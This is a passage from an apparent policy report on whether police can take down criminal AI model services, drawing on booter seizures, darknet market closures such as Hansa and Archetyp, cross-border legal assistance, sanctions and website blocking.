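NightmareStresser, which advertised itself as the longest-running booter, could support a pessimistic view of seizures. American authorities seized one of its domains in 2022 and had to seize its domains again in September 2026 (Greig, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, 2026). Prosecutors said customers had used it for hundreds of thousands of actual or attempted attacks since 2022 (Alaska Native News, *FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown*, 2026). Even if the first seizure had kept it offline for a month, it would have been available for about 98% of the time between the two seizures.

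Some operators have also returned to the business after a seizure. In May 2025, Polish police arrested four booter administrators, several of whom had run sites seized in earlier operations, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*. American authorities had seized more than 100 booter domains by April 2026, but the Justice Department acknowledges in *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* that booters "have continued to proliferate".

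But 23 operators never returned after the first wave. Two of them said openly that they were giving up, and tried to sell their domains and source code or looked for freelance work. One called the income risky and unsustainable, and linked to the FBI's announcement. The rest left quietly, so their reasons are less clear. Several other booters had closed a few weeks before the first wave, so the seizures cannot explain those closures.

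Users became more wary too. Five years earlier, people on Hack Forums, a popular site for novice hackers, mostly thought the British police lacked the skill to catch anyone. By 2023 some were discussing their fear of arrest, and far fewer claimed that booters were legal. These posts suggest a change in mood, but there were few of them, and the forum had banned booter sales years before and was no longer a major source of customers.

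Other online criminal markets have changed in similar ways, according to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026). Replacements still appear quickly, but markets now close sooner and no longer have time to build up many users. Administrators take fewer risks, and customers trust the sites less.

Seizures do have some effect. Those of December 2022 drove out nearly half of the operators they hit and left the others with much smaller businesses. There is little evidence that they reduced attacks for longer than six weeks, though nobody can observe how fast the trade would have grown without them. Even a six-week reduction is useful around Christmas, when police often carry out these operations, because children are at home, more people are playing online games and attacks on those games increase.

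Vu and colleagues argue that repeated seizures, warnings and pressure on suppliers could make booters too unreliable to operate at scale. That would leave attacks to "skilled individuals", which they would count as a success. The same result would be a much smaller success against a model service whose most dangerous customers are also the most persistent.

### Would a model service be slower to return?

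A self-hosted model service that loses only its domain should return about as fast as a booter does. The operator can buy another domain, point it at the same machines and tell customers on Telegram. Some operators would have a spare domain ready, as the booter in 2018 did.

Losing the stored model need not cause much delay either, if the operator has another copy. A model with 120 billion parameters, the size the seller of Luciferus claimed, takes up about 120 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Copying it to a new machine over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 16 minutes. The new copy would give the same answers as the old one, so the operator would not have to rebuild the product.

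Losing the accelerators is different because the operator has to buy or rent others before using the weights again. If that took 30 days (an invented figure) and police seized the new machines each time, a raid every 60 days would keep the service offline half the time. A typical returning booter would have to be raided every five and a half days for the same effect. With raids 142 days apart, as in the booter operation, the AI service would be online 79% of the time and the booter 98%.

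Preparing for a raid would also cost more. A spare domain costs a few dollars a year, but a second set of accelerators could double the operator's largest bill. The operator could keep the spare machines busy by spreading customers across both sites, so a raid would slow the service without stopping it. The operator would still need enough customers to pay for both sites.

Police would also need time to find the machines again after each raid. Dutch police took more than six months to find Hansa's servers a second time. If police could raid a model service only once every 180 days, each raid would have to keep it offline for 90 days to make it unavailable half the time. Some criminal groups now own their machines instead of renting them, which Europol says makes the machines harder to locate and seize. This could make raids on a model service rarer, though each successful raid would be more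 expensive for the operator.

How many customers came back would depend partly on how they used the service. A person who types questions into a website can try a new address immediately. A business or reseller connects through a programming interface, and its software will keep contacting the old address until someone changes it. One customer of a seized booter kept sending automated attack orders to its old domain for months, apparently without noticing. A customer of a model service would probably notice sooner, because the answers would stop arriving.

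Whether customers returned would also depend on what else was for sale. If a service ran an ordinary open-weight model, its customers could get similar answers from a competitor, and the operator might never win them back. If it had the only copy of a stolen model, customers would have a strong reason to wait and look for the new address. In that case, seizing its domain would do less lasting damage than the booter results suggest, while seizing its accelerators would at least make those customers wait.

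## Where do users go when a darknet market closes?

When a booter loses its domain, its customers can buy the same attack from another website within minutes. Switching is harder for customers of a darknet market, because they need sellers they can trust to send the drugs after being paid. Even so, the trade has usually recovered from police seizures within weeks or months. In 2017, police instead secretly ran a market themselves, partly to make users distrust every other market.

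### What a market has to rebuild

Darknet markets help strangers who can't go to court do business with each other. As Soska and Christin (2015) explain in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, the buyer pays the market, which holds the money in escrow and releases it to the seller once the goods arrive. If the buyer and seller disagree, the market's staff decide who gets the money. Buyers also rate sellers, and Tech4Humanity Lab's *Vendor Trust and Drug Pricing on Abacus* found that trusted sellers on one recent market could charge more.

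Escrow protects buyers from sellers, but the market's operators can steal from both by disappearing with all the money they hold. Users call this an exit scam.

A market also needs many buyers and sellers. Soska and Christin found that new markets either attracted them quickly or never became popular. A perfect copy of a closed market's software would still start with no users, so the first buyer or seller would have no reason to join.

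### How quickly trade recovered

Soska and Christin copied the pages of 35 markets a total of 1,908 times, mostly between 2013 and 2015, and analysed 16 of the markets in detail. Many markets required a review for every order, so they counted each review as one sale at the listed price. This underestimates sales because a buyer who ordered several items at once left only one review.

By this measure, Silk Road was selling about $300,000 of goods a day in early 2013. After the FBI closed it that October, many sellers moved to two competitors, Black Market Reloaded and Sheep. Both soon closed too, Sheep apparently in an exit scam. Yet by late January 2014, total sales on the markets that replaced them were far above Silk Road's level. The researchers have no data for the weeks around the seizure, so they can't say how far sales fell before recovering.

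Users became more cautious for a while. After each police operation or large theft, cannabis rose to as much as half of all sales, perhaps because it carries lighter penalties than other drugs. The usual mix returned after two to three months.

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) tracked payments instead of reviews, using Bitcoin records that Chainalysis had clustered by user. The data covered 31 markets and 24 closures, about half of them exit scams and most of the rest police raids. Total trade recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three.

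Those figures probably make recovery look faster than it was. The researchers used an indicator that stock traders rely on to spot changes in a trend. It shows when trade stops falling and starts to rise, which may be well before trade regains its old level.

The evidence on individual users is stronger. Five days after a closure, the number of regular users active on another market was 85% of what the researchers would have expected without the closure. In the first week, a single market took in an average of 66% of the users who moved. It was usually one of the largest markets or one that already shared many users with the closed site. *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets* similarly found that the earlier movements of stolen-data sellers between markets predicted where they went after a police operation.

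The users who moved were also the heaviest traders. Their median trade was $3,883, compared with $387 for those who did not move. Closing a market therefore mainly deterred people who had traded little, and most of the money stayed in the trade. Frequent customers of a model service would probably also be the ones to look for another if it closed, but they are not necessarily the most dangerous.

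### The sellers who vanished

The results of Operation Onymous, which closed Silk Road 2.0 in November 2014, seem at first to contradict this. In *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) studied five large markets for 41 weeks before the operation and 21 weeks after it. Police closed three of the five, and the researchers looked for those markets' dealers on the two that stayed open, Agora and Evolution.

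| Where dealers sold before the operation | Still selling on Agora or Evolution after 4 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 8% |
| Only on markets that stayed open | 75% | 81% |
| On both | 86% | 89% |

More than nine in ten dealers who had relied on the closed markets seem to have disappeared. But the researchers could follow dealers only by name, allowing for small changes in spelling. A dealer who chose a completely new name, moved to a smaller market or went back to selling on the street would look the same as one who had quit. ElBahrawy and colleagues could recognise a user who changed names but kept their Bitcoin wallet.

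Sales fell for nine weeks, even on the two markets that police had not touched, so the operation evidently frightened people whose markets were still open. Sales then rose far above their earlier level, and by March 2015 there were almost as many active dealers as before the operation. Prices never rose, which suggests that buyers never faced a serious shortage. Whether the dealers were newcomers or old ones using new names made little difference to the supply of drugs.

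Dealers who already sold on several markets lost the least. A customer with accounts at two model services could similarly switch to the other as soon as one closed.

### Operation Bayonet

In spring 2017, soon after Dutch police found Hansa's servers for the second time, they learned that the FBI was about to close AlphaBay, a much larger market. According to WIRED's *Operation Bayonet*, the Dutch decided to take over Hansa first and wait for AlphaBay's users to arrive.

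On 20 June, German police arrested Hansa's two administrators at home, while their computers were unlocked. Dutch officers immediately began copying Hansa to their own servers while the site stayed online. The two men handed over their passwords, and within three days the police had full control. A team of officers took turns impersonating the administrators, using old chat logs as a guide, and Hansa's four moderators didn't notice.

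The FBI took AlphaBay offline on 4 or 5 July without explanation. The leader of the Dutch team told KrebsOnSecurity that the FBI wanted the closure to look like an exit scam, so that users would go to another market without suspecting the police. More than 5,000 people a day registered at Hansa, eight times the usual number. The arrivals overwhelmed the Dutch police, who had to report every transaction to Europol under Dutch law. They closed registration for ten days, during which some members sold their accounts on Reddit, one for $40.

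Meanwhile, the police changed the site's software to identify its users:

- It saved users' passwords and kept a copy of each message before encrypting it. Many messages contained buyers' home addresses.
- It recorded the location data hidden in sellers' photographs before removing it. The police then faked a fault that deleted every photograph, so sellers had to upload them again. This alone gave the locations of more than 50 dealers.
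- It gave sellers a spreadsheet in place of a harmless backup file. When 64 of them opened it, their computers contacted the police and revealed their IP addresses.

The police closed Hansa on 20 July, after running it for 27 days and about 27,000 transactions, and announced the operation. They had some data on 420,000 users, including at least 10,000 home addresses. They also took 1,200 bitcoin, which they could do only because they had switched off a feature that stopped the market from spending users' money on its own.

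By early 2018, Dutch police had arrested a dozen leading sellers and visited about 50 buyers at home to warn them. That February, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA, 2018) reported "numerous" similar visits to suspected opioid buyers in the United States and the Netherlands. Fifty visits is about one for every 8,400 users in the Dutch data. If the operation deterred other users, it was mainly because they could not know whether the police had their address or planned to use it.

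The police also let drug dealing continue while they ran Hansa, banning only fentanyl. The head of the Dutch unit said the other sales would have taken place on another market anyway. The migration studies support his claim for regular buyers, but nobody can tell how many of the newcomers would have given up if AlphaBay had closed and Hansa had refused them.

### Did Bayonet do more lasting damage?

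The best evidence that it did comes from Dream Market, which became the largest market after the operation. In *Lost in the Dream?*, van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) examined all 220 sellers who joined Dream Market's forum in July and August 2017. They searched a darknet market search engine for each seller's name and PGP key, an encryption key that also lets a seller prove who they are.

Half of the 220 sellers had previously sold on AlphaBay, 8% on both AlphaBay and Hansa, and only 2% on Hansa alone. The other 40% had no known history. Among sellers with a history, about a third had changed their name, their key or both. After Hansa closed, few more sellers arrived from there, while the number with no known history kept growing. The researchers concluded that many sellers had abandoned their old identities because they feared the police knew them. If so, they also gave up their ratings and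 regular customers.

That reading is plausible, but it rests on small numbers. Hansa had 3,600 dealers at its height, and one of AlphaBay's staff said it had about 40,000. The study found roughly 110 sellers on Dream Market who came only from AlphaBay and about four who came only from Hansa. If sellers from both had moved there at the same rate, about ten would have come only from Hansa. The shortfall is therefore about six people, some of whom may have quit, moved elsewhere or been arrested.

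The sellers with no history are a larger group, but some were probably real beginners. The study doesn't report how many beginners joined Dream Market in an ordinary month, so we can't tell how unusual 40% was. It does show that a few sellers tried to change identity and failed, for example by registering a new key with an old email address, and others presumably succeeded.

On the other side, the Oxford Internet Institute's *A distributed resilience among darknet markets?* (2017) reports that total sales across the markets it monitored returned to their earlier level in less than a month. But its chart ends in July, at most eleven days after Hansa closed. The chart is good evidence that AlphaBay's closure had little effect on total sales, but weak evidence about whether the Hansa operation caused the fear it was meant to cause.

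Both findings can be true, because a seller who starts again under a new name loses income, while buyers can buy from somebody else. Nicolas Christin, who had measured the earlier closures with Soska, told WIRED that Bayonet caused a lot of upheaval in the short term, but that he did not know whether it lasted.

Users were still suspicious some years later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web* reports that Trend Micro found widespread concern among them that police might be monitoring markets or that administrators might run off with the money. But a site that helped buyers check sellers' records across markets made up for some of the lost trust.

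Police had damaged trust this way before. In the mid-2000s, FBI agent Keith Mularski became an administrator of DarkMarket, a leading forum for stolen data. Many experienced users responded by leaving large open sites for small groups of people they knew, according to Lusthaus's *The Cybercrime Industry*, which draws on interviews with almost 250 investigators, security professionals and former criminals. Lusthaus argues that police should attack the institutions that let criminals trust strangers, because small groups can't cooperate on the same scale, though he says this still needs to be tested.

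Splitting a drug market's thousands of users into small groups is probably an improvement. It could be a worse outcome with AI, because a small private service is harder to find and may be all a dangerous user needs.

### Archetyp, Abacus and BreachForums

Police closed another large drug market, Archetyp, in June 2025 and arrested eight people, including its founder. The market had about 3,200 sellers and more than 600,000 users, who traded drugs worth at least €250 million over five years, according to Eurojust's *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025).

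Fares followed the aftermath of Archetyp's closure for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation. Within hours, sellers were back on forums telling customers where to find them. Many moved first to two other markets, Abacus and TorZon. Scammers opened a fake "Archetyp V2" within two days, and others posed as well-known sellers.

Real sellers could prove who they were by signing a message with their old PGP key, which let buyers check that it came from the same person. Archetyp had encouraged sellers to use this method to bring their reputations from closed markets. A seller therefore no longer has to rebuild a reputation from nothing after an ordinary seizure. But a seller who thinks the police have identified the person behind the old name can't safely use the old key, so a takeover like Hansa's still harms sellers more than an ordinary seizure.

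The users who moved to Abacus overloaded the site, and it disappeared in early July. TRM Labs judges in *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam Amid Increasingly Unstable Western Darknet Marketplace* that the operators probably stole users' money, though police may have seized the site secretly. The company suggests in Infosecurity Magazine's *Abacus Market Shutters After Exit Scam, Say Experts* that Archetyp's seizure and the sudden growth made the operators fear they would be next. If that is right, seizing Archetyp also helped close Abacus.

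No one seems to have counted how much Archetyp's sellers sold before and after the closure, so there is no figure to compare with the earlier studies. Fares' evidence comes from open sources such as forum posts, which show that sellers were trying to resume business but not how much they sold. Some sellers may have stopped using markets. TRM Labs' *Europol Leads International Takedown of Longest Running Darknet Market Archetyp* reports that many now sell directly through messaging apps such as Telegram and Signal, where there is no market for police to seize.

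BreachForums, a forum for trading stolen data, has come back several times. The FBI arrested its founder, Conor Fitzpatrick, in March 2023, and other administrators reopened it that June. The FBI seized it in May 2024, but it was online again about two weeks later. It closed in April 2025 and reopened in July, after French police had arrested several suspected administrators. American and French authorities seized its domain in October.

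Stolen data is easier to bring back than a drug market, because members can post their copies of the same files on a new site. The forum's name was less durable than its data. In August 2025, a hacking group that had helped to run the forum warned that police controlled it. Nobody has proved this, but members had no good way to check, so even a false warning could keep them away.

### A service without sellers

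A rogue model service has much less to rebuild than any of these sites. A market needs buyers and sellers before it is useful, but a model service needs only the weights and enough accelerators to give its first customer the same answers it would give with a thousand. A large service is still cheaper to run per customer, because many people can share the same accelerators.

Customers need some trust in the seller, since several sellers of criminal AI have taken payments and delivered nothing. But customers can test a model service far more easily than they can test a drug dealer. They can pay for a day or a month, ask a few questions and judge many of the answers immediately. They don't need hundreds of strangers' reviews, and they lose only a small payment if the operator disappears.

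The evidence that users move quickly therefore applies to model services too, and their customers could probably move even faster, because they wouldn't have to agree on a new meeting place as buyers and sellers do. They would need another service with a similar model and spare computing power. The evidence that sellers lose their reputations is mostly not relevant to model services, because a model gives the same answers under any name. Only a well-known operator with loyal customers would have much reputation to lose.

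### Fear of who is reading

The other lesson from Hansa, that people may avoid a service if police could be running it, applies better to model services. A customer sends every question to the service, and the model has to process it as unencrypted text, so whoever controls the accelerators can normally read it. The police running Hansa had to sabotage the site's encryption to read users' messages, but at a model service they could just read the records.

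Police could often learn less from those records about who the customer is. A drug buyer has to give a delivery address, but a customer can ask for malware without giving a name, connect through Tor and pay in cryptocurrency. Police would have to rely on payments, connection records and details in the requests themselves. A classmate's photograph uploaded to make a fake nude would narrow the search considerably, but a general question about chemistry would not.

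Unlike drug buyers, frightened customers could also run a suitable open-weight model on their own computers if it is small enough, and no operator would see their questions. Fear should therefore deter customers most when the service offers a model they can't run themselves, such as a stolen one or one that needs a rack of accelerators.

Police who took over a model service would also have to decide how it should respond to requests. Dutch officers let most of Hansa's sales go ahead because buyers could have ordered the same drugs elsewhere. That argument would hardly justify letting a model help somebody make a biological weapon, particularly if no other service offered such a capable model. Refusing might alert the customer, and a deliberately wrong answer could still be dangerous. Taking over a service used mainly for fraud or fake nudes would be easier to justify, and officers could collect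 evidence for a few days before closing it.

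## What can be done when the host country refuses to help?

Dutch police could take over Hansa because German officers arrested its administrators and Lithuania helped with its servers. Locating the administrators and servers would have achieved much less if they had all been in a country that refused to help. Authorities usually start by asking the host country for help. When refused, they have sometimes acted against suppliers elsewhere, arrested operators who travel, imposed sanctions or had internet providers block the site.

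### How a request crosses a border

Police have no power to search a building in another country, so they ask that country to do it for them. The formal procedure is called mutual legal assistance. A Council of Europe assessment from 2014 describes the usual steps:

1. A prosecutor or police force writes a request setting out the facts, the offence and the evidence it wants.
2. A central authority, usually the justice ministry, checks the request, has it translated if necessary and sends it abroad.
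3. The foreign central authority checks it against its own law and passes it to a local prosecutor or police force.
4. They get a court order, and the police collect the data.
5. The results go back through the same offices.

Replies took 6 to 24 months, according to Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, which summarises the same assessment. That figure is more than a decade old, and a willing country can be much faster. Iceland copied Silk Road's server about six weeks after the American request. Six weeks is still about fifty times the 19 hours a typical booter took to return after the first wave of seizures.

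The main cybercrime treaty is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2026, but Russia and China have never joined. One of the convention's protocols would let investigators ask companies in other member countries directly for customer and domain records. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect and had only four by June.

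### When only one country forbids the act

Many countries will help only if the act is also a crime under their own law, a rule known as dual criminality. In May 2000, a computer worm called ILOVEYOU spread around the world from the Philippines. Investigators soon had a suspect, Onel de Guzman, but prosecutors dropped the case because no Philippine law covered what he had done. For the same reason, the Philippines could not extradite him to the United States. The country passed a law against such attacks within weeks, but it did not apply to acts committed before it passed.

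Under the Budapest Convention, dual criminality requires only that the underlying conduct be a crime in the country that receives the request, even if the two countries give the crime different names. A country with no law on AI could therefore still help against a reseller that uses stolen accounts. Extradition is stricter, because the offence must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least a year in prison in both countries.

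| What the service does | Crime that both countries may share | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Resells access through stolen accounts | Illegal access, or selling stolen credentials | Few legal ones |
| Takes payment and delivers nothing | Fraud | Few legal ones |
| Generates sexual images of children | Child sexual abuse material | Some countries may exempt images of children who do not exist |
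| Makes fake nudes of adults | Depends on national law | Many laws were written for real photographs |
| Writes malware on request | Supplying a hacking program | A general-purpose model has many lawful uses |
| Runs a copied model without a licence | Usually none | Few countries require a licence |

The UN's new cybercrime convention may or may not cover the malware case. The text published by the Council of the EU covers supplying a program "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes, if the supplier intends people to use it for those crimes. An operator who trained a model on malware and advertised it to hackers might be covered. One who removed the safeguards from a general chatbot has a better defence, even if some customers use it for the same crimes.

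Fake nudes also fit the convention's definition of an intimate image poorly. For adults, the definition requires a recording that was private when it was made. A model can produce a fake from an ordinary holiday photograph, so there may be no private recording.

Running a model without a licence is the hardest case. Suppose America made it a crime punishable by five years in prison, and investigators found a service in a friendly country with no such law. That country could lawfully decline to help. American prosecutors would then need evidence of some other crime, such as fraud by the operator. If they are worried that a customer might one day use the model to build a weapon, there may be no other crime yet.

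The UN convention expressly allows a country to help anyway. It also requires countries to preserve stored data on request for at least 60 days, generally without applying the shared-crime rule, but preserving a service's records does not take it offline. Some countries are less flexible under the Budapest Convention. Andorra, for example, will preserve data for offences outside that treaty's list only if the act is also a crime in Andorra, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

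### The UN convention

The UN General Assembly adopted the Cybercrime Convention in December 2024, and it opened for signature in October 2025, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that by 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed the convention, but it had only three of the 40 ratifications it needs. America has not signed. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have, and Russia planned to send it to parliament by the end of the year, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

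Once in force, the treaty could give investigators a legal basis for requesting help from countries that never joined the Budapest Convention. But a country may refuse any request that it thinks would harm its sovereignty, security or "other essential interests". It must give a reason, but that requirement would do little to stop a government determined to protect someone.

A country that refuses to extradite a suspect only because he is its citizen must, if asked, submit the case to its own prosecutors. This could matter for Russian operators, since Russia's constitution bars their extradition, but Russian prosecutors could still decide that there was no case.

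Reservations weaken the convention further. Qatar, one of the three countries to ratify, opted out of the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. Qatar's own laws may still punish the same acts, but investigators can't rely on the convention to guarantee that they do.

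Some governments already want to add a protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise the deliberate spreading of false information with AI. Companies that supplied advertising, technical support or payment services could also be liable if they knew, or should have known, about a customer's crimes. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, along with "extremism" and offences involving historical content. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a real gap before anyone adds new crimes.

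Making suppliers liable would help against a rogue model service, but governments that accepted Russia's whole list to get this would also help expand a system for pursuing dissidents. As Anjum and Abdalla describe them, neither proposal would require a licence to run a model.

### How far AI law reaches abroad

The EU's AI Act applies to companies anywhere that put AI systems on the European market, and to some companies whose systems' output is used there. Its new ban on nudification apps would therefore cover a service in Vladivostok that sells fake nudes to customers in Dublin. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

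An operator with no assets in Europe can ignore a fine. Legal assistance treaties may not help either, because they deal mainly with crimes and the Act's fines are administrative. Prosecutors would do better with a separate criminal law. In 2025, for example, Britain's government proposed making it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate child abuse images.

When European regulators can't reach a seller, EU market-surveillance rules let them order internet companies to restrict access to the seller's website, provided the product poses a serious risk and nothing else works. These rules also apply to AI systems, so regulators may have to block a distant operator's website to enforce the nudification ban.

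No major American or European proposal of 2026 seems to require a license just to run a model. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act targets developers and does not directly govern someone who later runs a copy of their model. China comes closer. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can also have non-compliant foreign services blocked. But these rules protect the public in China, so Chinese police have little reason under them to close a service that sells only to Americans.

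### Machines in a cooperative country: Hydra

A refusal from the operator's country matters less if the machines are somewhere else. First VPN, a criminal service, promised its users that it was not subject to any jurisdiction. Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, opened a case in May 2022 at France's request, and the joint investigation eventually shut First VPN down.

The best-known example is Hydra, a Russian-language darknet market that served mainly Russia and its neighbours. German police began investigating in August 2021 and found its servers in Germany. On 5 April 2022 they seized the servers and 543 bitcoin, worth about €23 million. Hydra had around 17 million customer accounts and 19,000 seller accounts, and the police estimated its 2020 sales at €1.23 billion.

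Germany did not need Russia's permission to do any of this. The seizure of Hydra also seems to have hurt the trade more than most market closures do. Chainalysis estimated that darknet markets together took in $1.5 billion in 2022, down from $3.1 billion the year before. These totals don't show how much of the drop was due to Hydra's closure, and several Russian-language markets were soon competing for its customers.

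Hydra's operators kept essential machines in a country whose police could seize them. The operators of a rogue model service might do the same, because German and Dutch data centres are good and the service's customers may be in Europe. But an operator who has read about Hydra could keep the accelerators in Russia and rent only the front end abroad. A raid abroad would then take only machines that the operator could replace in hours.

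### Arrest while travelling: Alexander Vinnik

An operator who is safe from arrest at home may still be arrested abroad. BTC-e, a cryptocurrency exchange popular with criminals, asked its customers for almost no identification. American prosecutors secretly charged Alexander Vinnik, a Russian, with running it, and waited for him to travel. In July 2017, Greek police arrested him on holiday at America's request.

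BTC-e went offline at the same time as the arrest, and American authorities seized its domain, so it is hard to say whether the arrest or the loss of the site did more damage. A successor called WEX opened about seven weeks later with many of the same customers, then collapsed in 2018.

Getting Vinnik to an American court took much longer. The United States, France and Russia all asked Greece to extradite him. Greece sent him to France first, where a court sentenced him to five years for money laundering, and he reached the United States in August 2022. He pleaded guilty in May 2024. In February 2025, the United States sent him back to Russia in exchange for Marc Fogel, an American teacher imprisoned there.

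Police can use this method only if they know the operator's name and the operator travels abroad. It would not work against the Storm-2139 defendant in Iran unless he travelled to a country willing to arrest him. It is also too slow to stop somebody from misusing a model next month. The threat of arrest may force operators to give up foreign holidays for the rest of their lives, but many will accept that.

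### Sanctions without a conviction

A government can sanction a foreign service without asking the host country, satisfying the shared-crime rule or convicting anyone first. Hosts such as Stark Industries mostly responded to sanctions by adopting new company names, but the sanctions later gave Dutch investigators grounds to arrest a supplier.

It is less clear whether a government can sanction software that nobody controls. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer that ran partly on code its creators could no longer change. A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that this code was not property, so the Treasury had exceeded its powers. Someone might argue the same about published model weights, but a model service has operators, machines and bank accounts that a government can name.

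Sanctions worked quickly against Autistici/Inventati (A/I), an Italian non-profit collective founded in 2001 that provided email and web hosting to activists, journalists and community groups. On 26 August 2026, America designated it a terrorist organisation, alleging that its services supported violent antifascist groups. May First, an organisation that supports A/I, explains that such a listing makes it illegal for Americans to provide services to the target. A/I lost its .org domain within two days and then lost access to its bank account.

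A/I announced on 6 September that it was closing. The closure affected about 16,000 email accounts, 1,500 websites and 10,000 blogs, according to CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider’s Server at US Request*. A/I's volunteers told the newspaper NRC that they wanted to protect donors and users from being linked to it. A service run by criminals would probably have bought another domain and carried on. Sanctions can therefore do most damage to organisations that operate openly and care what happens to their users.

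Then, on 13 October, Amsterdam police seized one of A/I's servers under an American request for legal assistance. "You simply carry that out," a police spokesperson said of such requests (De Koning, 2026, *Amsterdam police seize server belonging to leftist internet service provider A/I*). Police were copying the server for the Americans and planned to return it. A person involved in winding up A/I said the server was encrypted and contained nothing that could harm users.

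The seizure alarmed people beyond A/I's supporters. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Police quietly seize left-wing activist server for US government* that the Dutch Cloud Community, a trade body, demanded an explanation and that an opposition MP called the seizure a dangerous precedent. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, had already called the American listing an attack on independent internet infrastructure.

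The Netherlands can refuse requests, and in the 2014 Council of Europe assessment it listed the risk of discriminatory prosecution among its grounds for doing so. But by 16 October its prosecutors had made no public statement, so outsiders could not tell whether they had considered those grounds or what crime the Americans were investigating. The server may well contain evidence of a real crime. The silence is still harmful, because many of the most successful operations against criminal hosts have depended on Dutch help. If Dutch politicians conclude that America uses these requests against its political opponents, they may make it harder to get help against a rogue model service too.

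### Blocking by internet providers

If nobody can switch a service off, a government can order internet providers in its own country to block it. A provider can refuse to give out the IP address for the service's domain or to carry traffic to that address. Users can get around a block on the domain by looking up the address through a different DNS service, and around most blocks by using a VPN, which sends their traffic through a computer elsewhere.

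Most research on the effects of website blocking has looked at piracy sites. In *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), Danaher, Smith and Telang studied a British court order that blocked 53 such sites in November 2014. They compared heavy users of the sites with people who had used them little or not at all. Visits to the blocked sites fell by about 90%, total piracy among affected users fell by 22%, and visits to paid streaming sites rose by 6%. The film industry helped fund the research centre that produced the study, but the result is plausible because most people who want a free film will not spend long looking for one.

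Blocking a single site did much less. In a later paper with Hersh, the same researchers found that when British providers blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users moved to other piracy sites or used VPNs. Poort, Leenheer and colleagues (2014) found in *Baywatch* that blocking The Pirate Bay in the Netherlands had no lasting effect on the share of people who downloaded from illegal sources. A regulator who wanted to reduce the use of nudification services would therefore have to block most of the popular ones at the same time and keep adding new addresses to the blocklist.

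The Pirate Bay has survived raids and prosecution as well as blocking. Swedish police raided it in 2006, and it was back within three days. A court convicted its founders in 2009. Another raid in December 2014 took it offline for about seven weeks. By then it mostly held short links to files on its users' own computers. In 2012, somebody fitted a copy of the whole index into about 90 megabytes.

Sci-Hub, which gives away research papers, has faced lawsuits since 2015. Himmelstein and colleagues (2018) found that by March 2017 it held 85% of articles from subscription journals. An American court awarded the publisher Elsevier $15 million in damages against the site in 2017, but its founder, Alexandra Elbakyan, was outside America and did not pay. Sci-Hub also lost several domains, and courts in many countries ordered it blocked, yet it was still online in 2025.

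Both sites are good evidence that an operator can ignore foreign judgments for more than a decade, but they are weaker evidence about a large model service, because handing out a link or a stored paper takes far less computing power than running a large model. Blocking would do little to stop the most determined customers, who can install a VPN.

Blocks can also disrupt lawful services. Many unrelated websites share IP addresses, particularly behind companies such as Cloudflare, so blocking one address can cut off every site that uses it. In October 2024, Italy's anti-piracy system mistakenly blocked part of Google Drive for several hours. Blocking a model service behind a shared address would create the same risk.

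Neutral companies also bear some of the burden. Sony Music sued Quad9, a Swiss non-profit that looks up domain names, over a piracy site that Quad9 had no business relationship with. Quad9 won on appeal in Germany in 2023, after more than two years in court. In February 2026, the VPN company Windscribe alleged that Dutch authorities had taken one of its servers without a warrant (Tom's Hardware, *Dutch authorities allegedly seize VPN server without a warrant*, 2026). Windscribe said the server stored nothing useful to them. If that is right, the seizure disrupted a lawful business and produced no evidence.

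### Indifferent, protective and state-run

How well these measures work depends on why the country refuses. An indifferent state gains nothing from the service, but it may have no relevant law, too few trained investigators or more urgent crimes to deal with. The Philippines was in this position in 2000, and changed its law within weeks once the problem became embarrassing. Foreign investigators can offer such a country evidence and technical help, and base their request on a crime it already recognises.

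Asking for help from a state that protects the operator can harm the investigation, because an official may warn him. Investigators can demand confidentiality under the UN convention, but they can't enforce it. They would usually do better to look for suppliers in other countries and wait for the operator to travel abroad.

Protection can be unreliable, though. Russia did not help Germany close Hydra, but in December 2024 a Russian court sentenced the market's founder to life in prison. Alexander Volosovik ran his hosting business for years before a Moscow court put him under house arrest. Operators seem safest while they are useful to somebody powerful and cause no trouble at home. A model that helped Russians defraud other Russians could quickly lose its protection.

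A state that runs the service itself has no such reason to stop. In 2018, American prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a programmer they said had hacked for the North Korean government, but he has never appeared in an American court. A government can also keep its operators from travelling to countries that might arrest them. Other countries can still block the service and put pressure on any foreign company that connects it to the internet. If the government can't make enough accelerators of its own, they can try to stop it from buying more.

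## Could the hardware behind a copied model be found or denied?

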